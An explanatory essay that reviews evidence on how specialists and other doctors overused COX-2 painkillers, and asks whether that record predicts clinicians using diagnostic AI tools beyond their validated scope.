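# COX-2 drug overuse by specialists as evidence for how clinicians will use diagnostic AI beyond its validated scope

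## What off-label use, overuse and validated scope mean

COX-2 inhibitors, or coxibs, are painkillers that reached American pharmacies in 1999. Their makers designed them to treat arthritis as well as existing drugs while causing less stomach bleeding. Studies in the following years found that specialists prescribed coxibs more than primary care doctors did, and with less regard for which patients would benefit. Those findings may be evidence of how clinicians will use diagnostic AI, software that looks for signs of disease in scans, heart tracings or photographs of the skin. Developers test each tool for a specific task, on certain patients and with certain machines. Doctors can then use it on other patients or for other tasks, which US law generally allows.

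Whether the coxib record is good evidence about AI depends on what doctors did with coxibs, and "misuse" is too vague to describe it. A doctor can prescribe a drug in a way the regulator has not authorised, to a patient who would get no real advantage from it, or in a way researchers have not tested. Any of these can happen without the others.

### Why coxibs looked better than older painkillers

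Coxibs are non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), as are ibuprofen and naproxen. All NSAIDs block cyclo-oxygenase, an enzyme the body uses to make prostaglandins, chemicals involved in pain and inflammation. The enzyme has two main forms. According to the theory of the 1990s, COX-1 supported routine functions, such as protecting the stomach lining and helping blood to clot, while COX-2 appeared in inflamed tissue. Older NSAIDs block both forms, so they relieve joint pain but also weaken the stomach's protection. Witter's *Medical Officer Review* (1998), which assessed the coxib celecoxib for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), cited an estimate that the stomach and bowel complications of NSAIDs put about 107,000 Americans in hospital each year. Roughly 1% of patients who took an NSAID for three to six months had an ulcer, serious bleeding or a perforation, as did 2% to 4%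 of those who took one for a year.

A drug that blocked only COX-2 should relieve pain without harming the stomach, but in 1998 this was still largely a prediction. Witter pointed out that researchers had found COX-2 active in the healthy kidney and brain, and he told readers to keep asking whether the trials were "testing a drug, a theory, or both". The trials did show that patients on celecoxib had fewer ulcers visible through an endoscope, but many such ulcers heal without treatment and never cause symptoms. The FDA (1998) therefore described the safety advantage as something "hoped" for, said that only studies in many thousands more patients could settle the question, and kept the standard NSAID warning about stomach bleeding.

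The FDA approved celecoxib (Celebrex) on 31 December 1998 and rofecoxib (Vioxx) in May 1999. Merck, which made rofecoxib, withdrew it worldwide on 30 September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attack and stroke (FDA, *Vioxx (rofecoxib)*, 2004).

### Three boundaries a prescription can cross

A product's label is the official written statement of the uses a regulator has authorised. Off-label use is use for a condition, patient group or task that the label does not cover. *Celebrex*, a February 1999 pharmacology review by Elliott and Chan, reported that celecoxib's label at launch covered "the signs and symptoms of osteoarthritis and rheumatoid arthritis in adults". Its maker, Searle, had also asked for a general pain indication, but Witter found that the drug had worked convincingly only after dental surgery. Rofecoxib's first label, set out in the FDA's approval letter to Merck (FDA,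 1999), covered osteoarthritis, acute pain and menstrual pain. The FDA added rheumatoid arthritis later. For a time, then, treating a badly sprained ankle was on-label with rofecoxib but off-label with celecoxib, and the reverse was true of rheumatoid arthritis.

Neither list of uses mentioned the patient's stomach health. The letter to Merck forbade advertising that implied more safety than the trials had shown, but it did not restrict what doctors could prescribe. A doctor who gave rofecoxib to an otherwise healthy 45-year-old with an arthritic knee and no history of stomach trouble was therefore prescribing it on-label.

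Overuse means use in patients without a clear indication, whether or not the label allows it. A clear indication is a feature of the patient that gives a reason to prefer the new product to the older one. Coxibs relieved pain about as well as older NSAIDs but cost far more: in 2001 the average wholesale price per prescription was about $98 for celecoxib and $86 for rofecoxib, against $29 for a generic older NSAID, according to *Prescribing COX-2s for Patients New to Cyclo-oxygenase Inhibition Therapy* (2003). The case for paying more was that coxibs were thought to be safer for the stomach, so the usual clear indications were a past ulcer, older age, or treatment with corticosteroids or blood thinners. According to *Factors Associated with Celecoxib and Rofecoxib Utilization* (Rawson, Nourjah and colleagues, 2005), the American College of Rheumatology recommended coxibs as first-line treatment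 for osteoarthritis patients at raised risk of ulcers. Selectivity is how much more often a product goes to patients with a clear indication than to patients without one.

Overuse in this sense is a matter of degree. In *A Comparison of Cost Effectiveness Using Data from Randomized Trials*, van Staa, Leufkens and colleagues (2009) examined the records of about a million British patients on older NSAIDs. For every 1,000 patients treated for a year, general practitioners recorded 2.5 ulcers or similar events among those with no major risk factor and 10.5 among those with two or more. Pooled trials suggested that coxibs cut such events by 51%. If that holds for everyone, switching 1,000 low-risk patients to a coxib for a year would prevent between one and two events, and switching 1,000 high-risk patients would prevent about five. Low-risk patients do benefit, but only about a quarter as much,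 for the same price and with the same exposure to the drug's other effects.

The threshold for "clear" also affects the count. *Prescribing COX-2s for Patients New to Cyclo-oxygenase Inhibition Therapy* followed 1,312 adults in a Midwestern health plan who started a coxib in early 2000. It found that 65% had no risk factor if raised risk was taken to start at age 60, and 73% had none if it was taken to start at age 65. Some of this prescribing may also have been off-label, since 22% of the patients had low back pain as their main matching diagnosis and 19% had no matching diagnosis, though insurance claims often omit diagnoses and would have missed dentists' reasons for prescribing. The 65% still measures overuse, because it counts patients by stomach risk and would include an arthritis patient with a healthy stomach whose prescription was on-label. The studies that compared specialists with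 primary care doctors also mostly measured overuse.

The remaining boundary is the population in which researchers have studied the product. Elliott and Chan noted that the trials before celecoxib's launch had generally excluded patients at high risk of ulcers, and had established safety for only 12 weeks, or 24 in a few patients. A 70-year-old woman with a past ulcer therefore had the strongest reason to take celecoxib but the least evidence that it would be safe for her. RxFiles, a Canadian drug-information service, later listed safety in such patients as still unknown.

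Ordinary users differed from trial patients in other ways too. The large trials enrolled people with osteoarthritis or rheumatoid arthritis who needed an NSAID continuously. In the British records that van Staa and colleagues used, only 23% of patients on older NSAIDs and 46% of those on coxibs had a history of either disease, and many took their tablets on and off. These differences made coxibs much poorer value in ordinary use. Preventing one stomach event by switching to a coxib would have cost about $16,000 at the event rate seen in VIGOR, a large rofecoxib trial, but about $104,000 at the rates in the British records.

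Off-label use, overuse and use beyond validated scope do not nest. A woman of 68 who received rofecoxib for rheumatoid arthritis in 2000 was taking it off-label, because the FDA had not yet approved the drug for that disease. But her age gave her a clear indication for it, and VIGOR had enrolled about 8,000 people with the same disease.

### The same boundaries for an AI tool

The intended use of a medical device, including software, is the counterpart of a drug's authorised indications. It is the manufacturer's statement of what the device is for, who should use it, on which patients and in what setting. An AI tool's validated scope is the set of patients, inputs, tasks and settings in which someone has tested its accuracy. It can be narrower than the intended use, because regulators do not require testing of every combination that the intended use permits. Out-of-scope use is use outside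 the validated scope, whether or not it is also off-label. Three invented cases show how out-of-scope use differs from off-label use.

Suppose a hospital uses triage software to detect bleeding in the brain on head scans. Software of this kind, which regulators abbreviate as CADt, moves suspicious scans up the radiologist's reading queue, but it is not authorised to diagnose disease or rule it out. A junior doctor sees that the software has not flagged a patient's scan, is reassured, and sends the patient home before a radiologist has looked. The doctor is relying on the software's negative predictive value, the chance that a negative result is correct, which depends on how common bleeding is among the people scanned. This use is off-label because the doctor treated the missing flag as ruling out bleeding, even though the software worked as usual. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*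 identifies the same difficulty in European law, where a tool's stated purpose decides its legal status even though its influence on decisions depends on how people use it.

In another hospital, the label of a chest X-ray tool covers adult patients and doesn't specify a make of X-ray machine. The developer tested the tool on images from two manufacturers' machines. The hospital connects a portable machine from a third manufacturer. This use is on-label but outside the validated scope, and the doctors who read the results may not know that anything has changed.

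A family doctor sees a patient with a mole that has grown quickly and started to bleed. After deciding to refer him to a dermatologist, she photographs the mole with an authorised skin-lesion tool that its developer has tested thoroughly on patients like him. The result will not change the referral, so he has little to gain from it. This is overuse, and of the three cases it is the closest to giving a coxib to an arthritis patient with a healthy stomach.

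Advice to read the label helps with only some of these problems. *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications*, a syllabus from American radiology, imaging-informatics and medical-physics societies, tells users to learn a tool's cleared use from its FDA labelling, because using the tool beyond that may produce inaccurate results. This advice would have helped the junior doctor with the unflagged scan, but the hospital with the portable X-ray machine could have followed it exactly and still gone wrong.

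### Why doctors may go off-label, and when they should

In the United States, the FDA regulates medical products and the companies that make them, while the states license and discipline clinicians. According to FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"*, doctors may generally prescribe a marketed drug for an unapproved use that they judge medically appropriate. Similarly, the U.S. Code's *Practice of medicine* (2024) section protects a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer "any legally marketed device to a patient for any condition ...", provided they have a legitimate practitioner-patient relationship. This rule also covers AI tools that the FDA has authorised as devices.

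Manufacturers have less freedom than doctors. *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2024 law review note, explains that the FDA can treat a company's promotion of an off-label use as evidence of misbranding. According to RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on off-label communications* (2025), companies may still send clinicians scientific information about unapproved uses, on terms the agency set out in January 2025. Doctors can still face malpractice claims if an off-label choice was careless.

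Doctors are free to prescribe off-label because labels lag behind medicine. A company must apply, with evidence, to add a use to its drug's label, and may decide that the cost is not worth it. *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* (Bodie, 2021), a briefing for Congress, gives estimates that 12% to 38% of prescriptions in doctors' offices are off-label. The practice is routine in cancer care. A leading reference work accepted 451 uses of 43 cancer drugs, and 56% of those uses were not on the label. Children often receive drugs that companies tested only in adults. *Physician-Directed Applications*, a statement from American neurosurgeons (AANS), also describes off-label use for rare diseases, for which a trial may not be feasible.

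Much off-label use has weaker support than this. Bodie cites a 2006 study in which 21% of office prescriptions were off-label, and only 27% of those had strong scientific backing. In 2019 the FDA reminded doctors of the risks of a device called the Wingspan stent, which holds open narrowed arteries in the brain. A study had found more strokes and deaths when doctors used it outside its approved indications.

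Opinion is divided on whether clinicians should have the same latitude with AI. *Do Specialized Medical LLMs Demand a Radically New Approach*, a commentary on European device law, argues that regulators can learn from their long experience with clinicians who use products beyond their intended purpose. The 2024 law review note expresses more concern, because a doctor trained to weigh a drug's effects may not be equipped to judge how an algorithm will behave on unfamiliar data. Respondents to a pilot survey, *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, split on whether clinicians should use AI only for its designed purpose. One respondent compared use beyond that purpose to prescribing diabetes medicines for weight loss.

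### The inference from coxibs to AI

The argument that the coxib record predicts how clinicians will treat diagnostic AI needs four premises:

1. Specialists prescribed coxibs more than primary care doctors did, and less selectively.
2. This was overuse, and it came from the way doctors take up a new product, rather than from differences between their patients.
3. The causes behind it also act on clinicians who have diagnostic AI tools.
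4. Clinicians who pay little attention to which patients gain from a permitted product will also pay little attention to the limits of what its developer has tested.

If all four hold, clinicians, and perhaps specialists most of all, will use diagnostic AI with patients, for tasks and in settings for which nobody has validated it.

The prescribing studies can support the claim about what specialists did. They are less direct evidence of why, since specialists see sicker patients and a higher rate of use is not in itself overuse. Whether the same causes also apply to diagnostic AI depends on who pays for the software, who decides when it runs, and other facts that no study of painkillers could provide.

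The inference from overuse to out-of-scope use looks like the weakest step in the argument. The early celecoxib trials mostly excluded people at high risk of ulcers, so the typical case of coxib overuse, a low-risk arthritis patient, fell within the tested group. Her doctor spent money on a small benefit, whereas a doctor who lets triage software rule out a brain bleed risks a wrong answer. The same inattention may produce both, since in each case the clinician has to check the patient against a list of conditions that nothing forces her to consult. But doctors could also be more careful about error than about cost, in which case heavy prescribing of coxibs to low-risk patients would be a poor guide to how they will use AI.

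## What specialists did with COX-2 drugs

Two American studies compared specialists with primary care doctors directly, and both found that specialists chose coxibs more often. Showing that specialists also chose them less selectively is harder, because researchers have to compare each prescription with the patient's risk of stomach bleeding, and they used different lists of risk factors. Other studies looked at rheumatologists alone, at family doctors alone, or at doctors in general. They matter here because specialists' selectivity has to be judged against that of other doctors.

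### Specialists compared with primary care doctors

The larger comparison comes from a university-associated health plan in the American Midwest with 43,936 adult members. In *The Impact of Specialty Care on the Utilization of New Drugs*, De Smet, Bernstein and colleagues (2005) used the plan's pharmacy claims and clinical data to find 1,576 members who started long-term treatment with a coxib or an older NSAID between 1999 and 2002. They checked each patient's drug against an accepted guideline that took other illnesses into account. Coxib use was twice as high among specialists' patients as among primary care doctors' patients. Specialists followed the guideline 49% of the time and primary care doctors 67%.

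Compliance across all doctors was 62%, which implies that specialists treated a little over a quarter of the patients, or about 440 people. With groups of that size, the margin of error on the 18-point gap is about 5 points either way, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

But non-compliance covers two opposite errors. A doctor can depart from such a guideline by prescribing a coxib to someone with a healthy stomach, or by prescribing an older NSAID without stomach protection to someone who has had a bleeding ulcer. De Smet, Fendrick and colleagues (2006) name both errors in the title of their full paper, *Over and Under-utilization of Cyclooxygenase-2 Selective Inhibitors*. So the 51% of specialist prescribing that fell short was not all overuse. Overuse probably explains most of the compliance gap between the two groups of doctors, since specialists prescribed coxibs twice as often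 and so had fewer occasions to withhold one wrongly, but the compliance rates alone do not prove this.

Patino and colleagues (2003), in *The effects of physician specialty and patient comorbidities*, studied fewer patients in more detail. They reviewed the medical records of 452 people in a regional managed-care organisation who had received at least three consecutive NSAID prescriptions between June 1998 and April 2001. The odds of receiving a coxib were 3.4 times as high for patients of rheumatologists, who specialise in arthritis and related diseases, as for patients of family doctors and general practitioners. They were 2.3 times as high for patients of internists, who treat adults for a wide range of illnesses. Both figures allow for differences in the patients' recorded illnesses.

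If family doctors had given coxibs to 30% of their patients, an odds ratio of 3.4 would mean that rheumatologists gave them to about 59%. That is roughly double the rate, not 3.4 times, and is in line with the Midwestern plan. The two studies may have separated specialists from generalists differently, though, because many American internists work as primary care doctors.

Patino and colleagues also found that, across all doctors, patients with a history of stomach or bowel disease were more likely to receive a coxib (odds ratio 2.3). When they analysed each group of doctors separately, the difference was statistically significant only among family doctors and general practitioners.

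This is the most direct evidence that specialists were less selective, but it is weak. Dividing 452 patients by type of doctor and then by stomach history leaves few people in each group, and the result for a small group can miss statistical significance even when its doctors do favour high-risk patients. A significant result for family doctors and a non-significant one for rheumatologists also doesn't establish that the two differ. Patino and colleagues were suitably cautious and called specialists' use "perhaps less selective".

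Patients stopped just over half of the NSAID treatments in the study, but they were less likely to stop a coxib than an older drug (odds ratio 0.6), possibly because coxibs upset fewer stomachs. Whatever the reason, a doctor who started more patients on coxibs would have ended up with an even larger share of patients taking them.

### How closely rheumatologists followed stomach risk

A North American registry of rheumatologists' patients provides a much larger sample of specialist prescribing. *Assessment of coxib utilization by rheumatologists for nonsteroidal antiinflammatory drug gastroprotection* (Greenberg et al., 2006) used it to study 1,833 people with rheumatoid arthritis who were taking prescription NSAIDs. Of these patients, 65.8% were on a coxib. HealthDay's *Prescribing of COX-2 Before Withdrawal Was Nonselective* dates the observations to mid-2004, just before Merck withdrew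 rofecoxib.

The researchers counted each patient's risk factors for stomach bleeding. Among patients with no identifiable risk factor, 64.1% were taking a coxib. The share was 66.4% among those with one risk factor and 68.6% among those with two or more.

Dividing 68.6 by 64.1 gives a selectivity of 1.07, meaning that patients at the highest risk were only 7% more likely to be on a coxib than patients with no known risk. Doctors who ignored stomach risk would score 1. Because 64.1% of the no-risk patients were on a coxib, giving one to every high-risk patient would have raised the score to only 1.56. The rheumatologists were far below that limit, and 31.4% of their highest-risk patients were still taking an older NSAID. If the three risk groups were about equal in size, the true selectivity could be anywhere from 1 to about 1.15 from sampling error alone.

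The calculation is a little hard on the rheumatologists. Doctors could also protect a patient's stomach by pairing an older NSAID with a protective drug, such as a proton pump inhibitor, which reduces stomach acid, and 9.4% of the patients were on such a combination. Everyone in the study also had rheumatoid arthritis, which may itself be a reason for caution. *Prescribing COX-2s for Patients New to Cyclo-oxygenase Inhibition Therapy* describes SCORE, a tool Stanford researchers developed to estimate a person's risk of serious stomach damage from NSAIDs. Rheumatoid arthritis is one of its six criteria. By that standard every registry patient had some risk, which makes it easier to defend giving most of them a coxib, though it is harder to defend giving coxibs at nearly the same rate to patients with two or more further risk factors as to patients with none.

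*Accounting for the increase in NSAID expenditure* cites work by Joshua and colleagues, who found a similar pattern among rheumatology patients. Coxib use rose from 18% of patients three months after the drugs' release to 57% at 16 months, and prescribing was largely unrelated to stomach risk. Over the same period, use of other NSAIDs fell from 43% to 20%. Coxib use therefore rose by 39 points while use of other NSAIDs fell by 23. Unless many patients were taking both kinds, some must have started a coxib who would otherwise have taken neither.

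### Prescribing across the whole profession

Solomon, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2003), in *Determinants of selective cyclooxygenase-2 inhibitor prescribing*, investigated what best predicts which drug a patient will get. They studied 28,190 people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. All belonged to a state-run drug plan that paid for coxibs and older NSAIDs without restriction. Half had filled a prescription for a coxib, and for the other half the researchers randomly chose people who used older NSAIDs.

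They then built statistical models to tell the coxib users from the older-NSAID users, and scored each model with the C statistic. This is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen coxib user as more likely to be on a coxib than a randomly chosen older-NSAID user. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

A model that predicted coxib prescriptions using only the established risk factors for stomach bleeding scored 0.55, barely better than guessing. Adding the patients' other illnesses and characteristics raised the score to 0.66, and adding each doctor's general preference for coxibs raised it to 0.83. Which doctor a patient saw therefore predicted the prescription far better than the patient's risk factors for stomach bleeding did.

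There are two reasons to be cautious about the 0.83. Miller (2004), in *Determining Appropriate Use*, explains that the researchers calculated preferences for doctors who had prescribed a coxib to at least ten patients. If a patient's own prescription counted towards the doctor's score, the score would partly include the prescription it was used to predict, although with ten or more patients per doctor the effect should be modest. A more serious possibility is that the score reflects the type of practice, since a doctor who sees mostly severe arthritis might prescribe more coxibs for that reason. But the model already included the patients' recorded characteristics, so only differences missing from the records could have this effect. The doctors' own habits seem the more likely explanation.

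*National Trends in Cyclooxygenase-2 Inhibitor Use Since Market Release* (Dai, Stafford and Alexander, 2005) gives national figures from two large surveys of visits to doctors' offices and hospital clinics. Among visits where the doctor prescribed either a coxib or an older NSAID, coxibs accounted for 35% in 1999, 55% in 2000 and 61% in both 2001 and 2002.

UChicago Medicine's *Study shows drugs such as Vioxx and Celebrex were widely over-used* (2005) describes a study that used treatment guidelines to sort patients into four groups by their risk of stomach trouble. Patients at very low risk (31%) or low risk (42%) should have received an older NSAID. Those at moderate risk (25%) could have had either type of drug, depending on how long they needed treatment, and only the 2% at high risk should have started with a coxib. In the very-low-risk group, coxib use rose from 12% in 1999 to 40% in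 2001, then fell to 35% in 2002. In the low-risk group, it rose from 40% in 1999 to 66% in 2002.

American doctors therefore took some account of risk. In 2002 a low-risk patient was still nearly twice as likely to get a coxib as a very-low-risk one. But the ratio had been more than three to one in 1999, so doctors distinguished less between these two groups as the drugs became more popular. Between 1999 and 2002 the coxib share rose by 26 percentage points among all patients and by nearly as much, 23 points, among those with the least to gain.

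Dai and colleagues also calculated that more than 63% of the growth came from patients who could have taken an older NSAID. If those patients are the two lower-risk groups, they made up 73% of the total, so prescribing that ignored risk would have drawn about 73% of its growth from them. The 63% is consistent with doctors paying some attention to risk, though much less than the guidelines recommended.

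None of this evidence separates specialists from generalists. The fullest record for primary care alone is the Canadian CANOAR study, reported in *Appropriateness of NSAID and Coxib Prescribing for Patients With Osteoarthritis* (2004). It recruited Ontario family doctors from the top 10% of NSAID prescribers, and 119 of them filled in a one-page form at each visit between November 2000 and December 2001. The analysis covers 5,459 patients with osteoarthritis, 56% of whom received a coxib.

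Selectivity can be calculated from the published percentages. About 3,060 patients received coxibs, and 39% of these, or about 1,190, had no identified risk factor. Including patients on older NSAIDs, about 2,110 had no risk factor, and 57% of them got a coxib. Of the roughly 3,350 patients with at least one risk factor, 56% got one. The selectivity is 1.0, which is what it would be if doctors disregarded risk.

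| Study | Prescribers | Coxib share, no risk factor | Coxib share, at risk | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg and colleagues | Rheumatologists | 64% | 69% (two or more risk factors) | 1.07 |
| CANOAR | Ontario family doctors | 57% | 56% | 1.0 |
| Solomon and colleagues | Doctors of Medicare patients | 43% | 52% | 1.2 |

The last row is calculated from the proportion of patients in each half of the Medicare sample who had no risk factor, which was 17% of coxib users and 23% of older-NSAID users. The row's two shares would be different if the researchers had not sampled equal numbers of coxib and older-NSAID users.

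These scores are only roughly comparable, because the patients had different diseases and the researchers counted different risk factors. Ontario's family doctors did respond to obvious danger. Of 26 patients who had had a significant stomach or bowel event in the previous 60 days, 85% got a coxib, as did 79% of the 72 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. The doctors mostly disregarded age and high blood pressure, which the Canadian guidelines also listed as risks. The rheumatologists may also have responded to recent ulcers, but a simple count of risk factors wouldn't show it. Still, nothing in the table suggests that rheumatologists were less selective than family doctors.

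### Why estimates of overuse run from 17% to 73%

The share of coxib users with no risk factor was 17% in the Medicare study, 39% in Ontario, and 65% or 73% in the Midwestern health plan that *Prescribing COX-2s for Patients New to Cyclo-oxygenase Inhibition Therapy* examined. Much of this variation is unrelated to how carefully doctors prescribed.

Age accounts for a large part of the difference. Solomon and colleagues counted being 75 or older as a risk factor, and nearly everyone in their sample would have been at least 65. In the Midwestern plan, the average new coxib user was 49.5 years old. Only 18.8% were 60 or older and 6.8% were 65 or older, and the plan has two estimates because each of these ages was used as a risk threshold. Neither threshold has much biological basis. *Prescribing COX-2s for Patients New to Cyclo-oxygenase Inhibition Therapy* cites evidence that the risk rises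 steadily, by about 4% per year of age.

When almost everybody has a risk factor, overuse will look rare however carelessly doctors prescribe. About 20% of the Medicare sample had no risk factor, so prescribing at random would have led to an overuse rate of about 20%. The actual rate was 17%, only three points lower. In Ontario, 39% of all patients had no risk factor, exactly the same proportion as among coxib users. A low overuse rate in an elderly population is therefore weak evidence of careful prescribing, and selectivity is a better measure.

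The results also depend on how many risk factors each study counted. CANOAR included high blood pressure, which 34% of its patients had. The Midwestern researchers also used a broad list, which included heartburn, earlier use of stomach-protecting drugs and even a high dose of the coxib itself. A stricter list would have raised their 65% figure. However, they could look back through only one year of insurance claims, so a patient whose ulcer had healed three years earlier may have appeared risk-free.

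Some of the figures also have different denominators. The 17%, 39% and 65% are the shares of coxib users who were at low risk, while Dai and colleagues' 35% and the registry's 64% are the shares of low-risk patients who were on coxibs. If every doctor doubled the number of coxib prescriptions without changing the mix of people who got them, the share of low-risk patients on coxibs would double, but the share of coxib users at low risk would stay the same.

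Finally, a doctor might have chosen a coxib for a reason other than stomach risk, such as an older NSAID having failed to help. In the Midwestern plan, 45% of new coxib users had neither a risk factor nor a prescription for an older NSAID in the preceding year. This is probably the fairest estimate of clear overuse in that population, though it counts people who had taken only over-the-counter ibuprofen as never having tried an older NSAID. People with a risk factor were about as likely to have tried an older NSAID first as people without one. Doctors who were choosing by stomach risk would have started high-risk patients on a coxib and the others on the cheaper drug, so the lack of a difference is another sign that stomach risk was not guiding the choice.

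### High-risk patients who went without

Many high-risk patients did not receive a COX-2 drug, though nearly all would have if doctors had merely been generous with a drug they believed to be safer. According to AHRQ's *Physician prescribing preference plays a greater role than patient risk factors*, a summary of the Medicare study from the US government's health-research agency, over three-quarters of the patients who took older NSAIDs had at least one risk factor. Only 7% of these people were also taking a proton pump inhibitor or misoprostol, which protect the stomach.

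About 10,100 people in the Medicare sample were at risk and taking an older NSAID without protection, while about 2,400 were taking a coxib without any known risk. Underuse was therefore about four times as common as overuse. The exact ratio depends on the researchers' decisions to sample the two kinds of user equally and to treat everyone over 75 as needing protection, but only a very different sample would make the underuse look small.

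In Ontario, by contrast, more patients without a risk factor were on a coxib (about 1,190) than at-risk patients were on an older NSAID alone (about 740). Under the Canadian guidelines, 58% of all prescriptions were appropriate, with 74% appropriate for at-risk patients and 33% for patients with no risk factor. Older patients were no more likely than younger ones to receive a coxib. The doctors did know that age matters, since they added a stomach-protecting drug for 45% of patients over 79 and only 25% of those under 65. CANOAR raises the possibility that younger patients faced fewer obstacles to getting coxibs. Ontario's public drug plan for people aged 65 and over made coverage depend on a diagnosis of osteoarthritis.

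Greenberg and colleagues found that 24.7% of the rheumatologists' patients were taking an older NSAID without a stomach-protecting drug, though some of them would not have needed one. Another 18.9% were taking both a coxib and a stomach-protecting drug.

The neglect of high-risk patients was not limited to coxibs. *Nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), cyxlooxygenase-2 selective inhibitors (coxibs) and gastrointestinal harm*, a review covering almost 1.6 million patients, found that three-quarters of those with at least one risk factor were not prescribed a stomach-protecting drug. In individual primary care studies, doctors followed the prescribing guidelines for 9% to 27% of patients.

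Coxibs were both overused and underused because the patient's stomach risk had little influence on which drug doctors chose. Doctors who prescribe coxibs almost without regard to risk will give them to many people who don't need them and miss many who do. Enthusiastic doctors may also explain some of the overuse, and cautious doctors some of the underuse, given how much individual preference mattered in the Medicare study. Cutting coxib prescriptions across the board would have reduced overuse but made underuse worse.

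### Whether specialists' patients explain the difference

Specialists see sicker patients than primary care doctors do. In the Midwestern plan, primary care patients were younger and less likely to have other illnesses, so specialists might have prescribed more coxibs even if every doctor had followed the same rule. Epidemiologists call this confounding by case mix. Patino and colleagues adjusted for recorded illnesses and still found an odds ratio of 3.4 for rheumatologists, but records do not capture every difference between the patients family doctors refer and those they keep.

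Sicker patients justify more coxib use if they have a higher risk of stomach bleeding, but not if they just have worse joint pain, because coxibs relieve pain no better than older NSAIDs. In CANOAR, coxib use rose clearly with the severity of arthritis. It showed no significant trend with the number of stomach risk factors, although patients with four or more did receive coxibs more often. If specialists prescribed the same way, the severity of their patients' arthritis would explain some of their extra prescribing. That prescribing would still be overuse, because severe arthritis is not a clear indication for a coxib.

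Heart failure is a similar case. Patino and colleagues estimated that it quadrupled the odds of receiving a coxib, but the estimate is very imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.0 to 16.4. UChicago Medicine lists heart failure among the conditions that count against using either kind of NSAID.

The effect of case mix on the compliance rates is less obvious. A doctor who gave everyone a coxib would comply with a guideline whenever the patient needed one, so the doctor would look more careful if the patients were sicker. By this reasoning, specialists should have had an advantage, which makes their 49% look worse. But De Smet and colleagues also found that patients with arthritis, widespread muscle and joint pain or a past serious stomach complication were more likely to be on inappropriate treatment, as were older patients and those with coronary artery disease. These patients were evidently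 harder to treat according to the guideline, and specialists probably saw more of them. The 49% and 67% appear to be unadjusted, so harder cases may explain some of the gap, but it's not possible to say how much.

Another objection is that the Canadian guidelines CANOAR used date from 2000, a year after coxibs arrived, so it would be unfair to fault a doctor in 1999 for not following them. This could inflate estimates of overuse from the early years. It affects the comparison between types of doctor less, because both were judged by the same standard, and De Smet and colleagues reported that the two groups' patterns were similar over the period studied. The registry of rheumatologists' patients avoids this problem because its data come from 2004.

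The evidence hardest to reconcile with overuse by specialists comes from Quebec. *Prescription channeling of COX-2 inhibitors and traditional nonselective nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (Moride, Ducruet and colleagues, 2005) compared about 68,000 people who received a coxib under the province's public drug plan in 2000 with about 12,400 who received an older NSAID. Higher-risk patients were more likely to get the new drugs. The odds ratio for receiving a coxib was 4.2 for people aged 75 or over compared with those under 55, 1.6 for people who had already taken stomach-protecting drugs, and 1.2 for those with a diagnosis of stomach disease. Specialists were less likely than general practitioners to prescribe a coxib, the reverse of the American finding.

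The study is far larger than the American ones, but its evidence of selectivity rests mostly on age. The researchers had no record of what each prescription was for. Older people more often have osteoarthritis, which both coxibs' labels covered, so doctors may have been prescribing for the osteoarthritis rather than to protect the stomach. The odds ratio for known stomach disease was small, at 1.2. Pharmacia, which was selling celecoxib, paid for the study and employed one of its authors. It had a commercial interest in the result, because evidence that coxibs went to frailer patients would help to explain away reports of side effects. None of this makes the numbers wrong, and the researchers disclosed the funding.

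The reversal for specialists is modest. General practitioners wrote about 86% of the prescriptions for older NSAIDs, 85% of those for celecoxib and 88% of those for rofecoxib, so before adjustment the two kinds of doctor hardly differed. Quebec's specialists were also counted as one group, so surgeons and others who rarely used coxibs could have masked heavy prescribing by rheumatologists. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat higher use by specialists as a general rule. The evidence for higher use comes from two studies with about 2,000 patients in total, each from one American organisation, and the way a health system pays for drugs and refers patients could easily change the pattern.

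The claim that specialists prescribed coxibs more, and less selectively, is therefore somewhat too strong. In the American plans they did prescribe more, even after adjusting for recorded illness. The 2004 registry and the work of Joshua and colleagues also provide good evidence that rheumatologists took little account of stomach risk. The evidence that specialists were less selective than other doctors is weaker. It depends on a subgroup result from 452 patients and on compliance rates that mix two kinds of error, and Ontario's family doctors scored no better than the rheumatologists. It is safer to say that specialists prescribed more coxibs and were no more selective than anyone else. This may be nearly as discouraging for predictions about how experts will use a new tool, because the doctors who knew most about arthritis were not visibly better at deciding who needed the new drug.

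## The harm from wider COX-2 use and what restrained it

Giving coxibs to low-risk patients could cause harm as well as waste money. Coxib users have less stomach bleeding than people on older NSAIDs, but many people who started coxibs had not been taking an older NSAID. For them, the relevant comparison is with taking no NSAID, and a coxib can be safer than ibuprofen but still riskier than no drug. If enough such people start coxibs, stomach bleeding can become more common in the population. Coxibs also turned out to carry a risk to the heart, which had played no part in the original case for prescribing them.

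### How a safer drug can cause more bleeding

In a hypothetical population of 10,000 older people, 1,000 take an older NSAID. Each year, stomach bleeding would put 2 in every 1,000 non-users in hospital, 8 in every 1,000 people on older NSAIDs and 4 in every 1,000 on coxibs. These numbers are invented, but coxibs also carried half the bleeding risk of older NSAIDs in the large trials.

| | On an older NSAID | On a coxib | On neither | Bleeds per year |
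|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before coxibs | 1,000 | 0 | 9,000 | 26 |
| All 1,000 users switch | 0 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 22 |
| 500 switch and 500 new users start | 500 | 1,000 | 8,500 | 25 |
| Nobody switches and 1,000 new users start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 28 |

Switching 1,000 people from an older NSAID to a coxib prevents four bleeds, and starting a coxib in 1,000 people who took no NSAID causes two. Total bleeding therefore rises only if new users outnumber people who switch by more than two to one. In general, if *S* people switch and *A* people are added, the number of bleeds changes by *A*(*c* − *n*) − *S*(*o* − *c*), where *n*, *c* and *o* are the risks of a bleed with no NSAID, a coxib and an older NSAID.

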